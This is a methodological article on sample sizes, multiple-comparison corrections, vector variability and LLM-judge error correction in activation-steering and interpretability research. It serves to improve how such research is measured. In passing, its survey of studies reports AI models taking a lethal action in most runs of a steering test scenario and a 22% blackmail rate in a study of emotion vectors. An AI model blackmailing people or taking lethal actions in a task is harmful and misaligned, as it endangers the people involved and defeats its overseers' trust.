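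Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models with continuous scores. Setting ω² to 1/9 and the other variances to zero gives 969, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. However, ω² should be 1/12 under Miller's assumptions that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the number to 727. The advice is still a rough guide for differences of about 3 points, but detecting a steering effect of 20 points takes far fewer questions.

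### A pilot of 100 and a run of 1,000

Pan and Pan report both a small run and a large run of the same comparison, which published studies seldom do. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's new answer was correct for the changed problem. Some researchers score such tests only on problems the model originally got right, and Pan and Pan measured how much this selection raises the rate of correct answers. In the pilot of 100 problems, GLM-5.3's rate was 8.8 points higher on the selected problems than on all problems, with an interval from −1.5 to 19.1.

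An interval that includes zero did not mean there was no gap. Pan and Pan estimated that 100 problems would detect one of that size only 25% of the time, and that 80% power would take about 400. They ran 1,000. The rate was 58.1% on the selected problems and 50.7% on all of them, a gap of 7.4 points with an interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The interval had shrunk by a factor of 3.4, close to the √10 expected from ten times as many problems. (A subset and the whole group it belongs to are neither separate samples nor matched pairs, so they computed the intervals by resampling problems.)

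| Model | Gap in the pilot of 100 | Problems for 80% power, by the pilot | Problems in the final run | Final gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.8 points | about 400 | 1,000 | 7.4 points | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.8 points | about 1,800 | 300 | 6.0 points | 0.2 to 11.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.6 points | over 5,000 | 100 | 1.6 points | −3.4 to 6.6 |

Effects measured in a pilot are too noisy to use for choosing a sample size. The GLM-5.3 pilot somewhat overestimated the effect, and the DeepSeek pilot probably underestimated it. Planning from the DeepSeek estimate would have meant running 1,800 problems, when 300 were just enough, perhaps with some luck.

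Small pilots mislead more when researchers follow up or publish only the significant ones. With 100 problems, the interval for the GLM-5.3 gap would have excluded zero only if the measured gap had been above about 10 points. If the true gap were 7.4 points, every significant pilot of that size would have overstated it by more than a third. Comparing many layers and strengths and keeping the best exaggerates the gap further.

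It is safer to set δ to the smallest difference that would matter and to take only the share of flips from the pilot. If 38 of 100 pilot prompts flip and the smallest net change that would matter is 10 points, the paired formula gives 291 prompts. The true share of flips could be as high as 48%, in which case 369 prompts would be needed.

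## Errors that more trials do not remove

Adding trials reduces random error and narrows the confidence interval. It does not correct a rate that is wrong because the experimenter reported whichever of many settings happened to give the best result, because every trial used the same atypical steering vector, or because the judge misgraded the outputs. Any of these errors can shift the rate by more than the interval's half-width, and the interval does not account for them.

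### The best of many settings

Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, each with a true rate of 10%, runs 50 trials at each, and reports the highest measured rate. Each measured rate is typically off by 4.2 percentage points, so a few of the 20 will come out well above 10% by luck, including the one the researcher reports.

F(k) is the binomial probability that one setting gets k or fewer yeses. If the 20 settings are independent, the probability that all of them get k or fewer is F(k)²⁰. Under this distribution, the best count averages 9.3 yeses, or 18.5%. In 39% of such sweeps, the best setting gets at least ten yeses, which puts its Wilson interval entirely above the true rate.

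The next table gives the average rate of the best setting when every true rate is 10%.

| Settings tried | 50 trials each | 200 trials each | 800 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 15.7% | 12.7% |

Running more trials at every setting shrinks this bias because the measured rates vary less by chance. Quadrupling the trials roughly halves the gap between the best measured rate and the true rate of 10%. But even with 800 trials at each of 20 settings, or 16,000 outputs in total, the bias is still 2 percentage points, twice the standard error at a single setting.

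Rerunning the analysis on the same data doesn't correct the estimate, because the winning setting still has the nine yeses it got partly by luck. A bootstrap redraws from the same 50 outcomes, so its results also centre on 18%. New trials do help, since a second batch of 50 on new prompts, run only at the winning setting, averages 10%. Pooling both batches gives 14.3%, which is still too high, so the researcher has to report the second batch alone.

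Generating new outputs from the same prompts removes only part of the bias. A setting may have scored best partly because it happened to suit those prompts, and it will still suit them when they are reused.

The example is a bad case because its settings are independent and all have the same true rate. Real settings are seldom independent, since neighbouring layers behave alike and researchers usually test every setting on the same prompts. If half of the error variance is common to all 20 settings, the best one's measured rate averages about 16% instead of 18.5%. Real settings also differ in their true rates. If one has a true rate of 40% and the rest 10%, it scores highest almost every time and its measured rate is nearly unbiased. Selection biases the measured rate most when the settings have similar true rates or when none of them works, and a researcher cannot know beforehand whether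 that is so.

Sweeps of this kind are routine in steering research, and Lindsey's 20% for concept injection comes from one. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines. For methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the value with the best average score on the same prompts they used for the evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic.

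### Choosing on one set of prompts, measuring on another

The remedy is to split the prompts at random before the sweep, choose the setting on one part, and estimate its rate on the other. Luck in the first part then doesn't affect the estimate from the second, so the ordinary interval is valid again. The same applies to anything else the researcher picks after seeing results, including the wording of the question and the behaviour to report. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, kept the two that had shifted most after fine-tuning, wrote new questions for them, and reported only the results from those questions.

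A researcher dividing a fixed number of trials can set the size of the test set first, because the precision of the final rate depends on it alone. The remaining trials can go to the sweep, where mistakes do less harm. Choosing a second-best setting lowers the rate achieved, but the test set still measures that rate correctly.

A sweep needs few trials to find a setting that is clearly better than the rest. If one of 20 settings has a true rate of 30% and the others have 10%, 20 trials per setting will identify the best one about 70% of the time, and 50 trials per setting about 95%. A sensible plan for 1,400 outputs is therefore to use 1,000 for the sweep and 400 for the test, which gives a half-width of at most 5 points. If the best setting has a rate of only 12%, the sweep will usually miss it, but the chosen setting's true rate will be only 2 points lower.

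When prompts are scarce, the researcher can divide them into five parts, choose the setting on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test once. The average of the five results uses every prompt. But the repetitions may choose different settings, so the average describes the procedure of sweeping and choosing rather than the exact rate of any single setting.

### Corrections for many comparisons

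Some papers report a whole sweep, for example by plotting the rate at every layer and discussing which layers matter. Holding back prompts to retest only the best setting doesn't help in that case. With 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Šidák correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, widens every interval until the chance that they all hold is 95%. For k intervals, each needs the level

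0.95^(1/k)

For 20 intervals, the corrected confidence level is 99.74%, which raises z from 1.96 to 3.02, so keeping the same width takes 2.4 times as many trials. In the sweep with true rates of 10%, corrected Wilson intervals reduce the chance that the best-scoring setting's interval lies above the true rate from 39% to 6%. The correction does not change the estimate itself, and that setting's observed rate still averages 18.5%. Estimating the best setting's rate therefore still requires separate test prompts.

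Making fewer comparisons keeps each interval narrower. Comparing 20 settings with one unsteered control takes 20 intervals, while comparing every pair of settings takes 190 and raises z to 3.64.

The Šidák formula is exact for independent comparisons but stricter than necessary when results rise and fall together, as they do for neighbouring layers tested on the same prompts. The Romano–Wolf procedure accounts for this correlation. It first shifts the data so that no setting has an effect, then resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's results at every setting together. It records the largest test statistic across all settings in each resample. A setting counts as significant if its actual statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. If all settings behaved identically, this threshold would be no higher than for a single test. The procedure then removes the significant settings and repeats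 the test on the rest with a lower threshold.

Arawjo recommends Šidák for sets of intervals and Romano–Wolf for p-values, but Romano–Wolf only with at least 30 items because it is unstable with fewer. In one demonstration, he scored eight prompts for a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a smaller test. The highest-scoring prompt in a draw was not the best one 43% of the time. Even with the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 percentile-bootstrap intervals comparing pairs of prompts missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With corrected Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of draws, but they ruled out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out 97% of the time.

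### Results that rest on one vector

A steering vector built from other training examples would be somewhat different, and so would the rate measured with it. If every trial uses the same vector, the experiment samples only one vector from the population of possible vectors, no matter how many outputs it collects. Drawing many samples from one prompt causes the same kind of problem.

Let σ_v² be the variance of the true rate across vectors built from different examples. An experiment that spreads n independent trials over V vectors has a variance of roughly

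σ_v²/V + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose the average rate is 20% and the standard deviation across vectors, σ_v, is 5 points. With 1,000 trials on one vector, the usual formula gives a half-width of 2.5 points, but the estimate of the average rate for vectors of this kind is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Running 10,000 trials on that vector would barely reduce this uncertainty. Spreading 1,000 trials over ten vectors instead cuts the standard error from 5.2 points to 2.0.

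Whether the choice of training examples matters depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy one particular vector needs the rate for that vector only. But the claim "steering towards honesty reduces deception by 20 points" is about a method and a concept, so it should also hold for vectors trained on other examples.

Few interpretability studies measure this kind of variation. One that does examines circuits, small sets of connections inside a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers replace the signal on one connection at a time with the signal it would carry for an altered prompt, and record how much the output changes. They average this change over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest averages.

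Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit depends on the dataset. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For the resampling test, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts and repeated the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

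| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same or a similar source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of 20 connections each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 14 connections, and 0.79 means they share about 18. The circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

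Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues read this as a sign that individual connections are noisy while the broader mechanism is steadier. However, the rows are not quite comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. New datasets come closer to showing what would have happened with other examples, so 0.79 may be the better guide to ordinary variation.

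The variation starts with the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The choice of method mattered even more than the data. On one task, changing how the search averaged scores and replaced signals produced a circuit of 10 connections, only 3 of which were in the 28-connection reference circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

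This evidence applies only partly to steering. A circuit search keeps connections that score above a threshold and drops the rest, so small changes in scores produce different circuits. A steering vector is an average, with no threshold. Different vectors can also have similar effects. Braun and colleagues found that seven formats of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well overall. But the share of questions pushed the wrong way ranged from 29% to 43% depending on the format, and on the datasets that were hardest to steer, some formats moved the average score the wrong way.

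Rebuilding the vector from different examples of the same kind measures this more directly. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built vectors from ten random subsets of one pool, with 128 examples of each of the two opposite behaviours. Their steering scores averaged 0.966, where 1 is close to perfect, and ranged from 0.949 to 0.981. These differences are small, although subsets of one pool can share examples, which makes them more alike than fresh samples would be.

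Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples, training every method on five different subsets of 24 labelled examples for each of 50 concepts. They scored each output from 0 to 2, combining how clearly it expressed the concept with its relevance and fluency, and calculated each method's gain over the unsteered model.

| Method, on Gemma 2 2B | Average gain | Standard deviation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
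| A-PSR (a learned direction with variable strength) | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Mean difference | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | −0.02 | 0.03 |

For the mean-difference method, the gain varied between subsets by more than its average, but most of this spread is probably ordinary noise in the outputs and grades, because vectors built from shuffled labels, which represent no concept, varied almost as much. The result for A-PSR is more informative. Its standard deviation of 0.12 is about a fifth of the gain, so a study of one concept with one training set could easily report 0.5 or 0.75. Averaged over 50 concepts, each with its own examples, the variation would shrink to about 0.02. Concept-injection studies that use hundreds of vectors therefore already average out most of this error, but a study of one "desperation" vector does not.

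Measuring the variation costs little for mean-difference vectors, since the activations only have to be recorded once:

1. Draw as many training pairs as the original vector used, with replacement, and average their stored differences to get a new vector.
2. Repeat this 10 or 20 times.
3. Divide the planned trials among the vectors, with different test prompts for each.
4. Treat each vector as a cluster when calculating the standard error.

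Splitting 250 pairs into ten groups of 25 would exaggerate the variation between vectors, because a vector averaged over 25 pairs is noisier than one averaged over 250. Five vectors are enough to show that the variation is large, but too few to measure it precisely. With five, the true standard deviation between vectors could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 20, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times.

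### When the judge is wrong

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no grades. Its sensitivity is the share of true yeses that it grades yes, and its specificity is the share of true noes that it grades no. If the true rate is θ, the judge reports on average

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true rate is 5% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In every 100 outputs, the judge on average accepts 4.5 of the 5 true yeses and wrongly accepts 4.75 of the 95 noes. It therefore reports a rate of 9.25%, and more than half of its yeses are wrong. With 100,000 trials, the confidence interval would run from 9.1% to 9.4%, which excludes the true rate.

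At high rates, this judge underestimates instead, reporting 73% when the true rate is 80%. At a true rate of 33%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the reported rate is correct.

Comparing steered with unsteered outputs cancels some of the judge's error. If the true rate rises from 5% to 20%, the judge reports a rise from 9.25% to 22%. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the false yeses, but the measured difference is 12.75 points instead of 15, or 85% of its true size. Kaplan relies on this when he argues that a judge's biases cancel in before-and-after comparisons as long as they stay the same.

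Steering can easily change the judge's error rates, though. Strong steering fills the text with words related to the concept, and a judge may mistake those words for the behaviour. Suppose the vector has no effect on the true rate of 5% but lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 90%. The reported rate rises from 9.25% to 14%. With 1,000 independent trials per condition, this false effect is 3.3 standard errors from zero, and with 5,000 it is 7.4.

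### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p to find θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.05. The numerator subtracts the rate of false yeses that the judge would report if the behaviour never occurred, and dividing by 0.85 reverses the shrinkage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in the same way.

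Researchers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also graded. If the set is small, the estimates are very uncertain. For a judge that finds 88% of 30 true yeses, Anglin gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 96% for sensitivity. With 300 true yeses, the interval is 84% to 91%.

The interval for the corrected rate has to include this doubt. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the variance

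[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true noes and true yeses in the calibration set. They also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each estimate, as Agresti and Coull did for a single rate. The next table applies the formula to the example, with 100 true yeses in the calibration set.

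| Trials graded by the judge | True noes in the calibration set | Half-width for a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Correcting the rate but treating the judge's error rates as known would give a half-width of 2.1 points in the first row, less than half the correct figure. Most of the uncertainty there comes from the specificity, because 95% of the outputs are noes and a small error in the false-yes rate applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues derive the best split of the calibration labels, which here is about seven noes for each yes. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from raw judge grades almost never did.

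The denominator also affects the width of the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls it J and warns that the variance grows as 1/J². For the example judge, J is 0.85, so the correction widens the interval by 18%. For a judge with 65% sensitivity and specificity, J is 0.3, and the interval becomes more than three times as wide. The paper also warns against using one calibration set to correct several models, since the judge may make different mistakes on each model's outputs. The same reasoning applies to steered and unsteered outputs from one model.

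Sometimes the corrected rate is negative. If the judge reports a rate of 3% and its false-yes rate is 5%, the formula gives −2.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, sets such results to zero. Its intervals account for clustered data by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each resample also redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on 70 true matches and 94 true non-matches.

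A researcher who has human labels could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when using the judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected rate is more precise than human grading alone only for true rates between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it is never more precise. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone.

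### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction makes better use of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity. People grade a random sample of the outputs, and the researcher adds the average difference between their grades and the judge's to the judge's overall rate:

θ = (judge's rate on all outputs) + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

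Suppose the judge grades 4,000 outputs and marks 370 (9.25%) as yes. People grade a random sample of 200 of them and mark 10 (5%) as yes. The judge marks 19 of the same 200 (9.5%) as yes, including 9 of those 10. The corrected rate is 9.25% + 5% − 9.5% = 4.75%.

This version gives the judge full weight even if its grades are poor. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. At a weight of 0, the judge's grades have no effect. Here the best weight is about 0.48.

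| Method | Estimate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 9.3% | 0.9 points |
| Human labels only | 5.0% | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.7% | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 4.8% | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 4.9% | 2.4 points |

The raw rate has by far the narrowest interval and is the only one that excludes the true rate of 5%. These half-widths use the normal approximation, which is rough with only ten human yeses. The following code computes the last row:

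```python
import numpy as np

def corrected_rate(judge_all, judge, human, z=1.96):
    f_all, f, y = np.array(judge_all), np.array(judge), np.array(human)
    w = np.cov(y, f)[0, 1] / f_all.var()
    rate = y.mean() + w * (f_all.mean() - f.mean())
    var = (y - w*f).var(ddof=1) / len(y) + w**2 * f_all.var() / len(f_all)
    return rate, rate - z * var**0.5, rate + z * var**0.5

judge_all = [1]*370 + [0]*3630
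human     = [1]*10 + [0]*190
judge     = [1]*9 + [0] + [1]*10 + [0]*180
print(corrected_rate(judge_all, judge, human))   # 0.049, 0.025, 0.073
```

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the outputs under study. Labels from another condition can bias the estimate even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On unsteered outputs with a true rate of 5%, the example judge overestimates the rate by 4.25 points. If steering raised the true rate to 50%, the judge's estimate would be 47.5%, and subtracting 4.25 points would give about 43%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would correctly give 50%, an advantage that Lee and colleagues emphasise, but it would be biased if steering changed the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Labelling a random sample from each condition, without telling the graders which condition an output came from, protects against both problems.

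### High agreement and the number of human labels

Many papers check the judge on a small human-graded sample, report high agreement, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's raw grades. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no true difference between the conditions. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For yes-or-no grades, judges with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", produced false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to normal only above 0.99.

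This is probably because agreement depends on both random and systematic mistakes. A judge that makes fewer random mistakes agrees with people more often, but with less noise, its remaining bias towards one condition is easier to mistake for an effect.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data. He had six models grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47 for a difference). The models' agreement with the human scores on 30 essays per topic was "substantial", with a kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the raw model scores nevertheless found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because averaging the six models had not removed the biases they shared. With prediction-powered correction, the p-value was 0.31. When he repeated the corrected test with 300 different random choices of essays to label, it found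 a difference in 5% of them.

He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. How much the judge adds to them depends on ρ, here the correlation between its grades and the human ones. With N outputs in total, n labels are worth

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human labels. In the example with 4,000 outputs, ρ² is about 0.4, so the 200 labels are worth about 325. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. Judges of steering can fall short of the target. Yang and colleagues used grading prompts from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, whose developers had found a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and human raters, or a ρ² of 0.34. At that level even unlimited judge grades make 30 labels worth only about 45. The human raters correlated no better with each other, at 0.57, so some of the disagreement may come from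 the task.

Thirty labels are enough for Arawjo's tests to keep their false-positive rate near 5%, but a sample of 30 contains no yeses 21% of the time when the true rate is 5%. If the judge agrees with all 30 labels, the correction treats it as perfect, although its true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs per condition to the labelled set, one with a false yes and one with a false no.

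For planning, the number of human labels matters more than the number of judge grades. With a ρ² of 0.6 and 4,000 judged outputs, estimating a rate of 50% with a half-width of 5 points takes about 165 human labels, compared with 385 without the judge. The labels have to come from outputs that were not used to write the judge's instructions. A researcher who reads the disagreements, rewrites the instructions and reuses the same labels will underestimate the judge's errors, just as picking the best setting from a sweep overstates that setting's rate.

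## Sample sizes in published interpretability and steering studies

Published studies vary widely in how many trials they run and how much they report about the resulting error. The most quoted figure on reporting is for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

The primary source is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They used keywords, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to narrow down 46,114 articles from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of the 445, 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", which is narrower than using any statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the figure and adds that differences reported without an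 error analysis are not all noise.

The Wilson interval for 71 of 445 articles is 13% to 20%, but disagreement between reviewers may matter more than sampling error. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean different answers on about a quarter of the articles, though the question that produced the count of 71 may have been easier than most.

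The 16% figure covers benchmarks, so it does not measure how interpretability or steering studies report their results. The review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose even some of their questions at random. This matters to anyone who builds an evaluation set, because a confidence interval for a wider population of prompts assumes that the prompts tested were drawn at random from that population.

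*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that many AI research venues have no requirements or guidance on sample sizes, so papers use widely differing sample sizes or don't report them. It adds that most AI research, unlike psychology or medicine, does not depend on recruiting volunteers. NeurIPS, one of the conferences in Bean and colleagues' review, asks authors in a checklist whether they report error bars, but they can answer no and give a reason.

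### Nine studies from 2025 and 2026

The next table lists nine studies from 2025 or 2026 that changed or read a language model's activations and state how many prompts, concepts or models they tested. Many other studies meet these conditions, so the patterns described here apply only to these nine.

Four of them tested whether models notice injected concepts. The other five asked different questions:

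- Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured how each vector changed 67 behaviours.
- Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and tested whether steering and three other methods could reveal it.
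- Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared ways of finding a secret word that a model hints at but never says.
- *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered the model Qwen3.6-27B with the difference between prompts that promise grading by a script and prompts that promise grading by a person. A commenter reran several of the tests with extra controls.
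- Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on harmful medical advice and measured the change in their answers and activations.

Where trials share a prompt, word or concept, the last column gives two intervals. The narrower one treats the trials as independent, and the wider one accounts for what they share.

| Study | Prompts or concepts | Samples for each | Result | Uncertainty reported | Recomputed 95% interval |
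|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | 10 concepts, 50 sets of ten sentences | 10 positions per set | 88% of injections located | None | 85% to 91%, or 76% to 94% |
| *Latent Introspection* | 9 concepts | 10 vectors | 39.9% average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation | No count |
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 821 concepts | 1 at each of 5 strengths | 53.9% detected at the best layer | p-values | 52% to 55%, or 50% to 57%, if nearly all answers were coherent |
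| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 500 concepts | 100 | 38.2% detected | ±1.5 in a later comparison | 37.8% to 38.6%, or about 35% to 41% |
| Ong and colleagues | 96 prompts | 4 at each of 5 strengths | 33% to 50% of behaviour pairs affected | p-values, smallest detectable effect | No count, scores from 1 to 4 |
| Szablewski and colleagues | 61 trained models, 3 quirks | A "small set of prompts" for steering | Quirk identified 41.1% of the time, 16.3% in distilled copies | 95% intervals for each model | Already given |
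| Balasubramanian and Feizi | 20 secret words | 10 prompts | 80% found by the best method | None | 74% to 85%, or 58% to 92% |
| *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, rerun | 1 scenario | Apparently 50 | Lethal action in 54% of runs, or 88% with the vector reversed in sign | None beside the rates | 40% to 67%, and 76% to 94% |
| Kaplan | 30 questions | 6 paraphrases, 2 samples of each | Aligned answers fell from 96.6% to 84.5% | 95% interval for the fall, 8 to 17 points | 8 to 16 points, if all answers were independent |

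The number of model runs is a poor guide to how many independent trials a study has. Hahami and colleagues report 770,000 runs for the experiment in the table, which used ten concepts. Their stated counts multiply to 385,000, and runs without an injection might account for the rest. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 outputs per model from 96 prompts. They account for this by fitting one line per prompt, relating the judge's score to the steering strength, and testing the 96 slopes.

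Ong and colleagues also had to correct for 3,432 comparisons per model, because they checked 52 steered behaviours for 66 possible side effects each. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones to 5%. Steering one behaviour had about 22 to 33 significant side effects on average, so one or two of them may be false. That is acceptable for mapping side effects in general, but someone who cares about a particular side effect should test it again.

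Most of the counts are round, and fifty is especially common. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues used 50 test questions for a behaviour, and Lindsey later used 50 words. The commenter's rerun apparently used 50 runs per setting, since all 32 of its rates for two office scenarios are multiples of 2%. A round number may be adequate, but it seems more likely to come from habit than from calculation. Ong and colleagues, and also Kaplan, state the smallest effect their designs could detect.

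Error bars mean different things across the nine studies, and sometimes within one figure. Szablewski and colleagues plot 95% intervals for two methods beside standard errors for two others, so bars of equal length represent about twice as much uncertainty for the second pair. *Latent Introspection* plots one standard deviation either way, which describes how much results vary and does not shrink as the sample grows. A 95% interval would extend about 0.77 standard deviations either way if the paper's nine concepts are the independent units, but only 0.21 if all 90 combinations of concept and vector are independent.

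A p-value can also come from a comparison that tells readers little. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that detection rates across layers were significantly above zero, but a single genuine detection would be enough to show that a rate is above zero. Readers need to know how far the detection rate is above the rate in the controls, which an interval for that difference would show.

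Several headline results come from the best of many settings. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested steering on ten concepts at seven strengths and kept the best strength for each concept. Their method, an AI agent called HARP that searches a database of activations, scored 0.20 on average. Steering with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts, scored 0.02. The tenfold improvement the paper reports depends on a single score of about 0.2, because the sparse autoencoder scored above zero on only one of the ten concepts.

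Some studies also report rates without a usable denominator. The detection rates in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* exclude incoherent answers, and the study kept steering strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent at some layer. A rate from 821 concepts could therefore be based on only about 41 answers, with a half-width of up to 15 percentage points.

News reports often omit the number of runs behind a rate. IT Brief New Zealand, for example, gives only the percentage for the 22% blackmail rate in Anthropic's study of emotion vectors. The 95% confidence interval would be 13% to 35% with 50 runs and 20% to 25% with 1,000. Without the number of runs, readers also can't tell how precise the higher and lower rates under steering are.

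### Replications of concept injection

Several teams have repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists a successful replication on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with suitable prompting, and another on a Qwen model fine-tuned to notice steering. The fine-tuned model detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. This shows that training can produce the ability, but not that ordinary models have it.

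Sampling error cannot explain the differences between replications. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen3-235B's detection rate was 53.9% at one layer and 3.6% at another. In *Latent Introspection*, the model's probability of saying yes after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document on how introspection might work. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

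A detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injection, its adjusted detection score reached 97.3%. The adjustment subtracts the model's usual bias towards "NO", so a trial counts as a detection if the injection raises the logit for "YES" relative to "NO" at all. Without an injection, the logit for "YES" was 3.96 below the logit for "NO". The injection narrowed this gap by 3.19 on average, to 0.77, so a typical trial could count as a detection even though the model would still have answered "NO".

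The study's control matters more than the score. Injecting the same vectors during factual questions whose correct answer was no raised the logit for "YES" by 3.22, almost exactly as much as during the detection question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was close to zero. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent detection was only a general push towards answering yes. Lindsey found no such push in Claude, so the result may be specific to smaller models.

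A bias towards answering yes could not help the model with the next task, which was to pick which of ten sentences contained the injection. Its best accuracy was 88%, against 10% by chance. In another task, it had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. These tasks did more to settle the question than extra trials on the original task would have.

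Large samples help detect small effects. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply lowered detection at one layer from 3.6% to 1.6%. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% power would take about 990 trials per condition if the conditions were separate groups, so an experiment with 50 concepts would almost certainly have missed it. The reported p-value was below 0.001, but it comes from a chi-square test, which assumes the outputs are independent even though each concept appears at five strengths.

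Lederman and Mahowald, who wrote that paper, have also withdrawn their earlier interpretation of one control, in which they asked the model whether another model had received an injection. They call their first analysis of that experiment incomplete, though the number of trials was not the problem.

### Are small samples enough when effects are large?

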